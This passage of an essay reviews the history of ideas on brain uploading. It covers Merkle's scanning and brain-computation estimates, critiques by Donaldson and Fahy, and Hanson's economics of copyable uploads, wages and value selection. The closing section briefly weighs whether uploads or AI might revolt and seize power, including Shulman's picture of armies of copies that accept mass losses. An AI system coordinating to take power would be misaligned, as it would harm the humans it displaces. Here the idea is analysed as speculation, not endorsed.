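| Turning images into digital data | 270,000 converter chips at $200 each, plus camera chips | $62 million |
| Storing the results | 10¹⁶ bytes of optical tape, plus tape drives | up to $200 million |
| Computing | 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations at 2009 prices | $34 million |

This adds up to about $800 million, just inside the budget. But the total fits the budget only toward the end of Merkle's "one to two decades". In 1999, the computing alone would have cost more than three times the budget. On his figures, the total falls below a billion dollars after about sixteen years, around 2005. He gave no figures for writing the software or for a preliminary scan with optical microscopes, though he presumed that scan would be much cheaper than the main one.

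The figure of 10,000 operations per voxel was a guess, because nobody had written the software. But a bad guess wouldn't have mattered much while computing prices kept falling so quickly. If the software had needed a million operations per voxel, the project would have had to wait another ten years.

The resolution is a bigger risk. The smallest synaptic vesicles (the packets of chemicals that mark a synapse) are about 40 nanometres across, and Merkle admitted that they would be barely visible. Halving the width of a voxel would give eight times as many voxels. The extra computing would delay the project by less than five years, but the project would also need 8,000 microscopes, at a cost of $4 billion in 1989 prices. Merkle expected microscopes to get substantially cheaper within ten to twenty years, and thought that later ones would probably have stronger beams. He assumed neither improvement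 in his estimate, partly because he could find no reliable forecasts of beam strength.

### What the map leaves out

The raw images would take about 10²² bits, which was too much to store. Merkle planned to analyse them as they came in and keep only a "stick figure" of each neuron, with its type, branches and connections, and the type and estimated strength of each synapse. He allowed 100 bits for each of 10¹⁵ synapses, or 10¹⁷ bits in total.

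Merkle insisted on covering the whole brain, at least for his estimate. A cheaper project could map one typical piece of each region and assume that the rest is similar, but it would miss many of the long-range connections and much of what an adult brain has acquired through experience. He doubted that a general description of a few isolated regions would let anyone understand how Mozart composed the Mass in C Minor. Uploaders have even more reason to want the whole brain, since a map of typical pieces would not capture a particular person's memories.

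Besides a complete set of stick figures, running a mind requires knowing how strongly each part of a cell must be stimulated before it fires, and how slower chemical signals change the cell's behaviour over minutes or hours. Merkle listed these among the critical requirements for modelling, but said he would mostly stick to structure because covering function properly would "easily double the size of this paper". His forecasts therefore apply to the wiring diagram, and he set no date for a working model. If 100 bits per synapse proved to have missed something important, researchers would have no images to check, only slices that a thousand microscopes had already bombarded with electrons.

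### An argument about order

Merkle wanted the map partly out of curiosity and partly for medicine, but he also had an argument about AI. He thought AI was certain to succeed eventually, because nature has already produced intelligence and people can do what nature has done, but he couldn't say when. He quoted Minsky, who thought it might take 500 years or might be "just around the corner". If evolution took 100 million years, researchers who worked a hundred thousand times faster would still need a thousand years. Direct analysis of brains, he wrote, "might well be faster than rediscovering the basic principles of intelligence from scratch."

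This is a modest claim. Brain scanning had a schedule and AI didn't, so AI could have arrived either before or after brain scanning.

Merkle's argument is also not really one for uploads. His examples were vision research that borrowed from studies of the retina, similar work on the control of movement, and neural networks, which were already in at least one commercial product. In each case, people used what they had learned from brains to build machines of their own. He thought a deep understanding of natural systems might come to dominate the design of AI. On this view, a brain map might well help designed AI first, since designers can use a principle learned from one part of the map, while an uploader needs the whole map and a good model of everything on it.

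Scanning also depends on progress in AI, because the program that traces the cells has to recognise what is in the images, which was one of the things AI researchers had found hardest. Merkle argued that computers would learn to do it because people can, as he did for AI in general, and he admitted that this left open whether it would take "a few years or a few centuries". He was optimistic because the problem is unusually narrow. The lighting and viewing angle don't change, and cells contain only twenty or thirty kinds of organelle. That is a good reason to expect cell tracing before general intelligence, though not to expect either by a particular date.

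### How many operations a second?

In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), Merkle estimated how powerful a computer has to be to match a brain. One common method was to count synapses. About 10¹⁵ synapses working ten times a second would do 10¹⁶ operations a second. He also adapted Moravec's calculation from the retina and got between 10¹² and 10¹⁴ operations a second.

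Merkle's new idea was to use the brain's power supply as a limit, because nerve signals take energy and the brain has only so much of it:

- An adult brain uses about 25 watts. Some of this goes on things other than computing, so Merkle allowed 10 watts for useful work.
- Many nerve fibres have a fatty insulating sheath with a gap about every millimetre, and signals jump from gap to gap. Each jump charges and discharges the membrane, which behaves like a small capacitor.
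- A small gap has a capacitance of about 3 × 10⁻¹³ farads, and the insulated stretch next to it adds twice as much. Together they come to 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads.
- The voltage driving the signal is about 0.11 volts. The energy in a capacitor is half its capacitance times the voltage squared, so one jump uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules.
- Ten watts is ten joules a second, which pays for at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second.

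Merkle still had to convert jumps into synapse operations. People can recognise an image in about a tenth of a second, which leaves time for at most 100 synapses in a row. The signal probably travels about 100 millimetres in that time, so he estimated one synapse per millimetre, or one per jump.

This last step is the least reliable. It counts only the synapses a signal crosses one after another, but nerve fibres branch, so a signal can reach many synapses at once. The true number of synapse operations per jump could be much higher.

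Merkle concluded that the brain does between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, and the low end of this range matches Moravec's estimate of ten trillion. Much later, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, after consulting more than thirty experts, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match what the brain can do. As with Moravec's figure, an upload might need more.

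Merkle thought his energy limit was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten, but when he repeated the calculation for *Extropy* in 1993, he got over 600 times as much energy per jump. The new method assumes that 60,000 sodium channels at each gap all stay open for a full thousandth of a second. By the 1989 figures, this would let in more than 500 times the charge needed to change the voltage, so the later estimate is probably wrong. The higher energy estimate cut the limit to about 3 × 10¹² operations a second, but Merkle used 10¹⁶ to be safe.

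Spread over three years, the image analysis in the 1989 report takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, fourteen times Merkle's highest estimate for the brain itself, 10¹⁶. Simulating a synapse may well take more than one machine operation, and chips designed for image analysis might be bad at it. Still, anybody who could afford the scan would probably be close to affording a computer to run the result, though they would still need models of neurons and synapses.

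However, this doesn't put uploaders ahead. At the prices Merkle used for the scan, hardware for 10¹⁶ operations a second would cost about $2.5 million in 2009. AI designers could buy the same hardware without first paying for a thousand microscopes.

### Donaldson asks what the number means

Merkle posted the energy article to sci.nanotech in June 1989, about two months before the Foresight Institute printed it. Near the end, he looked forward to a desktop nanocomputer that could do 10²⁵ gate operations a second and would have the abilities of a billion to a trillion people. Dividing 10²⁵ by the two ends of his range for the brain gives those numbers. This treats one switch of a logic gate as equal to a whole synapse operation, even though a computer uses many gates just to multiply two numbers.

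The cryonicist Thomas Donaldson had a more basic complaint. He thought he might find reasons to doubt the estimate by a factor of ten, but called that trivia. He asked, "what is the SIGNIFICANCE of his computational power estimate, anyway?" He argued that fast gates aren't enough to make a machine think. Somebody has to write the software and work out how to connect the gates, and a computer that is very fast at one kind of problem may be very slow at another. He also argued that much of what people knew about ordinary computers, which do one thing at a time, wouldn't help with a machine that does many things at once.

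In *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits* (1989), Merkle agreed about the software and the connections, but he thought people would solve both problems, by copying if necessary. With instruments that could image a brain down to its molecules, researchers could learn what each small part does and build something that does the same. Then they could connect the parts as they are in the brain, even if the "grand pattern" remained a mystery. Hanson's comparison between uploading and porting software is based on the same idea.

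Copying the brain is a good answer to Donaldson if the goal is an upload, because the brain supplies both the software and the wiring plan. It helps much less with designing a mind from scratch. Merkle's estimate shows only that designers will eventually have enough hardware, and they could still not know what to run on it.

Merkle thought researchers were more likely to combine what they learned from brains and from writing intelligent programs than to succeed by pure copying. Once they understood enough about both, they could build "a very powerful thinking system", which would be a designed AI that drew heavily on neuroscience.

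He also worried that such a system would do roughly what its makers had designed it to do, because the people who set its tasks might not be "someone we like very much". He was less impressed by the fear that it would turn on its makers like Frankenstein's monster. Uploading doesn't remove the worry about who controls the system, since somebody still owns the hardware and decides whose brain to copy.

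### Reading a brain molecule by molecule

The 1989 scan would image membranes, and the molecules would have to be inferred from stains. In his work on cryonics, Merkle proposed using nanotechnology to record the molecules directly. His article "Molecular Repair of the Brain" appeared in *Cryonics* in October 1989, and he summarised it in his reply to Fahy (1991), a critique also titled *Molecular Repair of the Brain*. The plan was to divide a frozen brain into pieces small enough for molecular instruments to examine, then record the position and orientation of every major molecule. A computer would correct the damage in this description, and the corrected version would serve as the blueprint for a healthy brain.

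The repairs happen entirely in the database. Merkle compared this to a text editor, which deletes a word without scraping ink off paper. For patients who wanted to keep their original molecules, he suggested storing the molecules in a sort of filing cabinet until it was time to put them back, though he thought the worry was absurd.

Fahy, a cryobiologist, concentrated on the rebuilding. Merkle had suggested doing it at very low temperatures, where molecules have too little thermal energy for ordinary chemical reactions. Fahy thought it was far from clear that machines could force the right reactions mechanically. Merkle replied that highly reactive molecules would undergo those reactions if a machine held them in exactly the right place.

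Uploading avoids this dispute because it doesn't require rebuilding anything from frozen tissue. Merkle's reply lists six ways to use the corrected description. The least demanding is to build an "artificial brain" with the simplest technology that can support consciousness and human thought. He thought this would very likely become possible, but knew that some people wouldn't accept the result as the same person. Fahy also objected that the more function a brain has lost, the more structure it has probably lost, and the harder it is to infer what used to be there. That objection does apply to uploads.

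Donaldson thought molecules were the wrong place to start. In an article for Alcor's *Cryonics* (1990), he pointed out that every molecule in a brain could be in perfect repair while the cells were still too damaged to live. Biologists already know a lot about cells, so a repair device that can identify a neuron's type has a good deal of information about how to repair it. A device that works only from molecules has to derive all this again, which takes a great deal of computation.

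He also repeated his old complaint in a new form, asking exactly which computations the repair machines would perform. Showing that a computer could store a brain wasn't enough for him, since brains exist and so the storage is obviously possible. He thought most of the work would be recognition, such as telling a membrane from a mitochondrion and working out which synapse connects to which neuron. Computer scientists had mostly failed at this kind of problem with ordinary machines, and only neural networks had come close to doing it in a reasonable time.

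Much of this also applies to uploading. A list of molecular positions contains far more information than Merkle's stick figures, so nobody would have to guess a synapse's strength from its appearance. But a program would still have to find the synapses in the list, and somebody would have to work out how they behave, as with the output of Drexler's disassembler. Donaldson added that nobody yet knew which physical changes store long-term memories, although he expected them to survive a lot of damage.

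### How many bits is a person?

Merkle returned to the subject in his 1993 article on uploading for *Extropy*, which More and Vita-More reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader*. He began by arguing that the brain is a material object, that the laws of physics describe how material objects behave, and that computers can model those laws, so a computer can model a brain. The practical difficulty is how much detail the model needs, and he worked through the possibilities from the bottom up.

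A brain is about 10 centimetres across. Recording an atom's position to within a hundredth of a nanometre, which is close enough to tell what it's bonded to, takes about 33 bits in each of three dimensions. A few more bits for the type of atom bring the total to about 100 bits for each of 10²⁶ atoms. Merkle noted that memory was on course to store a bit in a single atom between 2010 and 2020. At that density, a description of every atom in the brain would fit in about 100 litres.

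Describing a brain molecule by molecule takes much less space than describing it atom by atom, and describing it synapse by synapse takes less still. A protein may have thousands of atoms, but 150 bits are enough to give its type, position and orientation, because proteins of the same type nearly always fold in the same way.

Merkle also looked at two estimates of memory alone. Christopher Cherniak had assumed that the cortex had 10¹³ synapses available for memory and that each stored one bit. Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research instead analysed experiments in which people looked at pictures, read text or listened to music and then took sensitive tests of what they remembered. They retained about two bits per second of any material, which adds up to a few hundred megabytes over a lifetime.

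| What the file describes | Bits |
|---|---|
| Every atom in the brain | 10²⁸ |
| Every synapse, at 100 bits each | 10¹⁷ |
| Memory in the cortex, at one bit per synapse (Cherniak) | 10¹³ |
| What people retain over a lifetime, judging by tests (Landauer) | 10⁹ |

An uploader can't use the smaller estimates without understanding how the brain stores information, because nobody could look at a brain and pick out Landauer's few hundred megabytes. His figure also leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, which his tests didn't measure. Uploading was supposed to require less understanding, but that means storing more data. Merkle settled on 10¹⁶ operations a second and 10¹⁸ bits, enough to describe every neuron, synapse and travelling nerve signal. He expected a computer with this capacity to fit into a cubic centimetre early in the twenty-first century.

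He admitted that no such model would behave exactly like the original for long. Tiny errors grow, as they do in weather forecasts, and the upload would eventually make a different choice about something the person had decided on a whim. Merkle didn't think this mattered as long as the errors were smaller than the effects of a beer or a night's sleep. He suggested testing the upload's behaviour and asking it whether it still felt like itself. Like Moravec's button, these tests could miss some faults. An upload that had lost some old memories might pass, because it wouldn't know what it had forgotten.

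Merkle was 41 when he wrote the article and thought that uploading was "only a few decades" away. He advised readers who might not live that long to sign up for cryonics.

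## 1994: Hanson's case for uploads first and what would follow

Merkle had worked out what it would take to make an upload, and Hanson wanted to know how uploads would affect everyone's wages. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), he recalled writing "If Uploads Come First" over the Christmas break of 1993, halfway through his first year of graduate school in economics. He thought some simple economic theory would help, because people who speculated about the future usually knew more natural science than social science.

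Hanson argues that uploads will arrive before designed AI, then describes what would happen if they did. Readers who reject his argument can still learn from the economics, most of which would hold whenever uploads arrived, as long as human-level AI wasn't already doing the work.

### The timing argument

As its title suggests, the article is conditional, and it gives no dates. But Hanson also called the scenario "rather likely". His reasons come to roughly this:

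1. Designing human-level intelligence from scratch is extremely hard. Hanson mostly assumed this. He pointed to the complexity of the brain, but a footnote admits that many AI researchers disagree.
2. Computers will match the brain's power well before anyone knows how to program a mind. He argued for this one. Software keeps improving long after the hardware exists, and programmers in 1994 could get far more out of a thirty-year-old computer than anyone could when it was new. He thought existing hardware might already be good enough for a slow AI that rarely deals with the physical world, such as an AI contract lawyer.
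3. Small brain units can be modelled well enough. Hanson argued that ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and that brains tolerate small disturbances, so a good enough model should exist. He assumed that people would find it before they learned to design minds.
4. People will be able to read the units, their states and their connections out of a real brain. He assumed this too, and cited Merkle's scanning report.
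5. All the unit models running together will behave like the original person, even if nobody understands how the brain works on a larger scale. This is where the comparison with porting software comes in.
6. Somebody will pay for it. Without designed AI, human intelligence is still scarce, so even an upload with crude eyes and fingers could earn good money by writing novels or doing mathematics. This follows fairly directly from the first premise.

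The porting analogy is sound but limited, because a programmer who ports software has a manual for the original language, while neuroscientists would have to work out the language from examples. A small mistake about a common type of synapse would be repeated throughout the brain. Neuroscientists could at least practise first on animals with small brains.

Hanson's argument is weakest where its first and third premises together require the study of brain units to finish before AI research does. He didn't compare how fast the two were moving. Brain research might also help AI designers before it makes uploads possible, as Merkle's argument suggested.

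The second premise may even count against uploads coming first, because the longer fast hardware is available before anyone understands intelligence, the more trial and error AI designers can do with it.

Hanson later supported the first premise in *The Age of Em*. He had asked researchers with at least twenty years in AI how far their fields had come in that time, and they typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability. At that pace, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries in all, unless someone found one method that worked across many fields.

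### The seven-millimetre upload

An upload on fast hardware would find an ordinary body too slow, so Hanson imagined a smaller one. An arm 260 times shorter than ours, with a hand that moves at the same speed, finishes a gesture in a 260th of the time. A human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall would therefore suit a mind that runs about 260 times faster than ours.

He assumed that a brain model needs 10¹⁵ instructions a second at ordinary speed, plus 10¹⁵ bits of fast memory, and that it runs on Drexler's mechanical nanocomputers. He said that such a brain would fit in the tiny skull and use about 16 watts, but he left out the arithmetic. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, lists the specifications of Drexler's design, which make it possible to check:

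- Running 260 times faster takes 2.6 × 10¹⁷ instructions a second.
- One nanocomputer does about a billion operations a second on 60 billionths of a watt. The upload needs 260 million of them, and together they use about 16 watts.
- Each nanocomputer is a cube 400 nanometres across, so 260 million take up about 0.017 cubic millimetres. Memory at 40 cubic nanometres per bit adds 0.04.
- A human brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres, shrunk 260 times in each direction, would occupy about 0.077 cubic millimetres. The hardware fits with roughly a quarter of the space to spare.

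Heat is a bigger problem. The upload would have only about 27 square millimetres of skin, and its surface would reach roughly 1,500 °C if it could lose heat only by radiation. Hanson wrote that these uploads would "glow like Tinkerbell in air", or might live underwater to keep cool. Underwater looks like the better choice, because diamond burns in air well below that temperature. He also thought billions of them could live and work in one high-rise, given enough power and cooling. A billion would need 16 gigawatts, about the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors.

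Bigger, slower bodies could run much cooler by using reversible computing, which wastes less energy because it avoids erasing information. According to Freitas, Merkle suggested that nearly reversible operations could cut the energy per instruction at least a hundredfold, though the computer would run more slowly.

Speed would change an upload's interests as well as its body. At 260 times human speed, savings that earn 5 percent a year would take about 3,700 subjective years to double, so saving would be much less attractive. Computers and spaceships would seem slow. A colleague running at human speed who took five minutes to answer a question would keep the upload waiting for nearly 22 subjective hours.

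That last problem is the main reason to expect communities of uploads to settle on common speeds. Hanson thought that people learn most jobs by watching and working with others. The first uploads would work mostly with humans and manage machinery built for human speeds, so running much faster might not be worth the cost of the hardware. As uploads became more common, a group could agree on a higher speed, and its members could then train each other and do business without waiting. Newcomers would have good reason to match that speed. Memory costs also favor higher speeds, because an upload needs the same memory however fast it thinks, and a faster one gets more work out of it.

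Hanson expected that if fast communities also built up wealth faster, interest rates would rise with their speed. Slower people, including ordinary humans, would then earn very good returns if they had money to save.

### How copying lowers wages

At ordinary human speed, the same hardware would use about 0.06 watts, roughly 1/400 of what a brain uses, so an upload could live very cheaply. It could also be copied.

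Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether more people like her exist. The original would keep her job, spouse and paintings, and a copy would have to start from scratch. If somebody offers to pay for the copy, she agrees if she thinks its life would be worth living. If lawyers earn much more than a copy needs to live on, the copy can start in debt and pay back the cost of its brain and body.

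As an example with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 human contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year each, and clients spend $1 billion a year on contracts whatever the price. A copy pays $6,000 a year for power, repairs and her loan, and wants $4,000 for herself, so she will not work for less than $10,000 a year. Human lawyers leave for other work when the wage drops below $40,000. The copies work at human speed, and each decides for herself whether to make another.

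| Contract lawyers | Yearly wage | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 humans | $100,000 | A copy could earn ten times her minimum, so lenders pay for more |
| 10,000 humans, 10,000 copies | $50,000 | Copying continues |
| 10,000 humans, 15,000 copies | $40,000 | Humans start to leave and copies take their place |
| 100,000 copies | $10,000 | Copying stops |

Clients now get ten times as much legal work for the same money. The lenders get repaid, and every copy would rather exist than not, but the human lawyers have lost their profession to copies of one person. If clients had wanted less extra legal work, there would have been fewer copies, but the wage would still have fallen to $10,000.

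The example depends on the copies competing with each other. If the whole family agreed to limit its numbers, it could keep the wage high, as any monopoly can. Hanson's argument therefore requires enough willing uploads that they can't all conspire. He did expect some families to control their copying centrally to recover the cost of training, much as software companies charge more than it costs to make another disc.

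He also listed several things that would slow the process. Early uploads would have poor bodies, so janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'. Creative trades might suffer if too many workers thought alike. Contract law might benefit, though, because a large family of identical lawyers could build a strong reputation. In trades where no upload had experience, copies would borrow money to retrain whenever the wage was high enough to repay the loan.

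Hanson also wondered whether uploads would go mad or stop learning after a few hundred or a thousand subjective years. If they did, employers would have to keep going back to younger backups, because at 260 times human speed a thousand subjective years would pass in less than four calendar years.

Pirates who stole one copy of an upload might also make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. Hanson expected uploads to be somewhat paranoid about this and suggested skulls that self-destruct if anyone breaks in.

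### Machines that help and machines that replace

Machines have taken over particular jobs for two centuries, and wages have risen. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, written a few years after 1994, Hanson tried to explain how wages could still eventually collapse despite that history. The paper covers any machine that can do a person's job, whether an upload or a designed AI.

Its simplest model starts with a standard equation for the economy's output:

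Y = A Lᵅ Kᵝ Mᵞ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents describe how much each input matters. Because the inputs are multiplied, more computers make each worker more valuable. But Hanson also set L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines intelligent enough to replace them. Because H and U are added, each additional machine worker competes with human workers.

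Output can be consumed (C) or used to make more capital:

Y = C + K′ + P(M′ + U′)

The primes stand for the amount added per year, and P is the price of a computer. A worker's wage is what one more worker would add to output, αY/L. What happens to it depends on P:

- While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers. U is zero, the wage is αY/H, and people get richer as long as output grows faster than the population.
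- Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until the wage drops to the cost of keeping a computer for a year. That cost is (I + d)P, where I is the interest rate and d is the rate at which computers lose value as newer ones get cheaper. If I and d stay constant, wages now fall exactly as fast as computer prices.

The growth rate changes too. If general technology improves at rate a and the human population grows at rate n, the economy's steady growth rate is:

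- Before machine workers: (a + αn + γd) / (1 − β − γ)
- After: (a + (α + γ)d) / (1 − β − α − γ)

In the second formula, labour's exponent α is added to that of computers, because factories can now make workers. Hanson's example set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with technology improving by 1 percent a year and population growing by 1.5 percent. He assumed that computer prices halve every two years, which makes d about 35 percent. The first formula then gives growth of 4.3 percent a year and the second gives 45 percent. At the second rate, the economy would double about every 18 months, while wages would halve every two years.

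He then tried more realistic versions. In one, customers insist on human service for some jobs, perhaps for status. If that keeps human labour's exponent at 0.05 instead of zero, the economy doubles every 27 months and human wages rise along with output. In another, machines take over jobs gradually, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. If people's advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile of jobs as at the 25th, machines could go from doing a quarter of all job types to three quarters in four years. Over those four years, output per person would more than double and human wages would fall by a quarter.

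The tenfold jump in growth depends almost entirely on computers continuing to get cheaper. If d is zero, the second formula gives 4.3 percent, the same as Hanson's figure for the old economy. Wages would also stop falling, although they might already be too low for a human to live on. A version in which technology improves with practice is even more sensitive to its assumptions. Lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 in that version cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth becomes impossible. Hanson took this as a sign that his main estimate was conservative, but it also suggests that the exact numbers are not very reliable.

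The part of his story in which machines help workers has held up well. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) attributes 16 percent of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019 to labour's falling share of output. It estimates that further automation should still raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries it covers.

Economists disagree more about the other half. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also ties wages to the cost of the computing that could replace a worker, and finds that labour's share of income shrinks toward zero. But in that model workers as a group never earn less than they did before human-level AI, because they could always produce things among themselves as they did before. Restrepo points out that this no longer holds if production needs another scarce input, since workers would have to compete with the machines for it. Hanson's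 model has diminishing returns to all its inputs together, as one would expect if land or something like it were scarce. That probably explains why his workers can end up worse off.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes another possibility, in which labour can keep a fixed share of output however much computing there is if some essential physical task still requires people. Uploads might rule this out, because Hanson thought an upload in a well-made android body could do any physical job a human can.

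Whether uploads or designed AI arrive first, then, makes little difference to a human who lives on wages. It matters more to the machine workers, because an upload would earn her own wages and owe part of them to her lenders, while a designed AI's wages would probably go straight to its owner. In the 1994 article, Hanson compared having loyal human-level AIs to owning a hundred slaves.

### Which copies survive

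Hanson agreed that uploads would start with human motives, which is the usual argument for making them the first superhuman minds. But he didn't expect typical human motives to last.

Hanson started with ordinary evolution. If children tend to inherit their parents' values, people who want large families should eventually outnumber everyone else. The Hutterites, an American religious group, had averaged nine children per family for a century. But human generations are slow, and the world changes too fast for evolution to keep up. Uploads would remove this delay, because a copy needs no childhood or schooling. A copy would also have almost exactly its parent's values.

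If 999 of a thousand uploads never copy themselves and the other doubles her numbers every month, after ten months there will be 1,024 of her, more than all the others combined. Most uploads will then have her values, even though nobody's values have changed. A perfect scan guarantees that each upload is like the person it came from, but it does very little to determine what the average upload will be like.

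Lenders would speed this up. Suppose a second upload in the lawyer example has the same skills and will accept $8,000 a year. She is safer to lend to than the first, because she has more left over to repay her loan if wages fall. Her copies would push the wage down to $8,000, and the first upload's copies would have to accept less than they wanted or leave the profession. Hanson expected investors to look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values".

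He didn't think that uploads would become as poor as possible. Selection would favour whatever earned a family the best long-term return, which it could then spend on more copies. From this he made several predictions:

- Uploads would worry less about death. Suppose that ten copies try risky projects, nine fail and lose their hardware, and the tenth earns twenty times what each copy cost. The family has doubled its money. Uploads who think of the nine as murdered would refuse the deal, while those who compare it to forgetting a drunken party would accept, and their families would grow.
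- They would take risks that pay off on average, but would be more careful with bets big enough to ruin the whole family.
- Leisure would survive to the extent that it made them more productive. Other "frills" would go.
- Almost nobody would have children. Early technology probably couldn't simulate how a child's brain develops, and even later a child would take decades to raise when copies of trained adults were available immediately. Hanson thought that the desire for children might be the hardest value to change.

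In his 2007 remarks, Hanson added that male uploads might far outnumber female ones, because men dominated the top levels of the kinds of achievement that would get people copied.

The mechanism is convincing if copying is cheap and nobody restricts it, but how far it would go is less clear. Accurate copying makes selection fast but limits it to the people already scanned. Hanson recognised this, and expected further change to depend on how much uploads' values drifted with age or under extreme conditions. He also feared that somebody would try drugs or torture, rerunning the experiment from the same backup until it worked. He hoped this would be unnecessary because people are varied enough already, and suggested that a copy with a million siblings would try hard to be different. He based that suggestion on a claim that identical twins who live together differ more than those raised apart,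 but cited no study.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, thought the pressure would go further. An employer could save an upload at its most alert, run a fresh copy for each short task, and delete that copy before it got tired. Shulman estimated that this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks under an hour. At subsistence wages, even a small advantage could let families of copies that accept deletion outbid everyone else for hardware. These families would be "superorganisms", whose members readily die for the group's aims.

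Hanson disagreed in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He argued that copies who spend years in different jobs learn different things, and that there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A family that kept going back to the same saved copy would lose much of that learning. He also suspected that breeding for extreme loyalty would weaken some other trait, such as mental agility. But he expected copies to agree before their creation that their lives would end when they could no longer pay for them. Both forecasts describe a future less familiar than some people hoped uploads would bring.

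### People who own no capital

Hanson thought that almost everyone could still end up better off. Uploads would make the world richer, and much of what they earned would go to repay loans, so anyone who owned shares in the lenders would get some of that money. So a person with an ordinary mix of investments could lose their job for good and still keep getting richer.

By Hanson's account, though, most wealth before the transition would consist of people's ability to work rather than investments, and uploads would make that ability less valuable. He suggested that people sell fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. This could work if they did it early, but the price of future wages would drop as soon as buyers began to expect uploads, so people who waited for clear evidence would have nothing valuable left to sell.

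This would leave out many people. Trammell reports in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth and that 42 percent owned no stocks in 2022. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and automation adds little to the value of a cheap house. Trammell was writing about AI and robots, but uploads would similarly pay their lenders and leave everyone else out. As a remedy, Trammell proposes a global tax on capital that rises steeply with wealth.

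Somebody with no savings and a wage too low to buy food would have to rely on family, charity or the government. They could try to become an upload, but they would need a loan for the scan and would then compete with copies with centuries of experience.

Hanson proposed taxing uploads and copying, and giving the money to those who would otherwise lose. The tax rate could be low. With growth of 45 percent a year, the economy in his later model would be about ninety times bigger after ten years, and a 1 percent tax would raise nearly as much as the whole economy had produced at the start. Getting a government to do this would be harder. Hanson warned that political systems often miss deals that would benefit everybody, and that people who had failed to diversify would later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

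The bioethicist James Hughes thought Hanson was much too relaxed about all this. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia", and their argument about it became the 2007 exchange. Hughes wanted a basic income guarantee, limits on how many copies uploads could make, and laws to protect them at work, such as one requiring every upload to spend 30 percent of its processing time on its own enrichment.

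Hanson asked who counted as poor, since a human without a job might still have a far higher income than any upload. A single copy, he said, might have almost nothing while her enormous family of copies was collectively rich. Hughes replied, "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you", but later admitted that deciding whether to treat such a family as one rich person or a vast number of poor ones was a serious problem.

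Hanson also doubted that governments could enforce a high minimum wage for uploads. If an upload costs $1 a year to run and the legal wage is $100, a businessman who needs 10,000 workers can pay $1 million, or secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000, and his copies won't complain to the authorities. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer in the world that could run an upload. Hughes agreed that this would take global governance.

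This is a good argument against trying to keep upload wages high, but not against a basic income for humans. A basic income needs only enough tax revenue to support people who can't compete, and it could leave upload wages unchanged. Hanson also had a moral reason for not wanting to restrict copying. He thought that creating someone whose life is worth living is good, so a policy that prevented billions of uploads from existing would need large benefits to justify it. Hughes thought that only people who already exist have rights, and no economic model will settle that disagreement.

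Hanson complained that Hughes had mistaken a forecast for a recommendation. He said economists usually start with a lightly regulated case because it is simple, and then study what regulation would change. His complaint is fair about the wage argument, but the 1994 article also recommended that researchers help speed up upload technology.

### Would a delay help?

Hanson expected many voters to want uploading banned, because people who objected to competition from foreign workers would hardly welcome "machine-people" with strange values. He thought a ban would only postpone the transition until another country allowed uploading or somebody did it in secret.

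He also argued that delay would make the transition worse. To use invented numbers again, suppose the first upload costs $1 million a year to run. Only a few highly paid people are worth copying at that price, and everybody else has time to adjust. If the cost halves every two years and a ban lasts twenty years, the first legal upload costs about $1,000 a year. Copies can then move into nearly every job as fast as factories can build the hardware. The first few dozen people scanned would also have a bigger lead, because cheap hardware would let their uploads run fast and gain experience before rivals arrived. Billions of their copies might fill almost all jobs.

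The argument works only if the ban stops uploading but does not restrict computers. Limiting hardware would avoid the problem, but would cost far more and be harder to enforce. Hanson also left out what people might do with the extra years. A government could use those years to give everyone a share of the capital, which could make even a sudden transition much less painful. Without a plan like that, he is probably right that a ban on uploading would make things worse.

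Hanson's timing argument makes a sudden transition likely even without a ban. He expected computers to match the brain well before anyone could design a mind, but he thought uploads would have to wait for better brain models and scanners. By then, the hardware might already be cheap. Speeding up brain research, as he recommended, would make the transition less sudden. Slower progress in computers would also help, though he didn't suggest it.

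### Would uploads revolt?

Hanson answered people who feared that uploads would seize power by comparing uploads to short people, who could kill all the tall people tonight if they coordinated. They don't, he argued, because some of their best friends are tall, and because once one group has been murdered for its property, another group, such as blond people, might be next. Revolts and wars are more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners, so he wanted uploads to live among ordinary people and use the same banks and markets. He warned against banishing them to space or the sea, taxing them especially heavily, or treating them as property, and thought similar advice applied to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

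This is hard to reconcile with his description of upload life. Uploads who are 7 millimetres tall, live underwater and wait 22 hours for a human to answer wouldn't make many human friends. They could still share courts and banks with humans, but they would be doing nearly all the work while humans lived on the interest from loans to them. Tall people don't live off short people in this way. Humans would also be outnumbered, slow and easy to identify, which would make them vulnerable if uploads resented their creditors.

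Copies might also coordinate more easily than short people do. Shulman pointed out that an army or police force made up of copies of one trusted person could keep its values stable by regularly replacing its members with fresh copies from the same backup. Such a group might also accept losses that no human army would. Shulman imagined a surprise attack that destroys the enemy but kills 90 percent of the attackers. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary individuals, but a superorganism made up of copies could replace its dead as soon as it had built new hardware.

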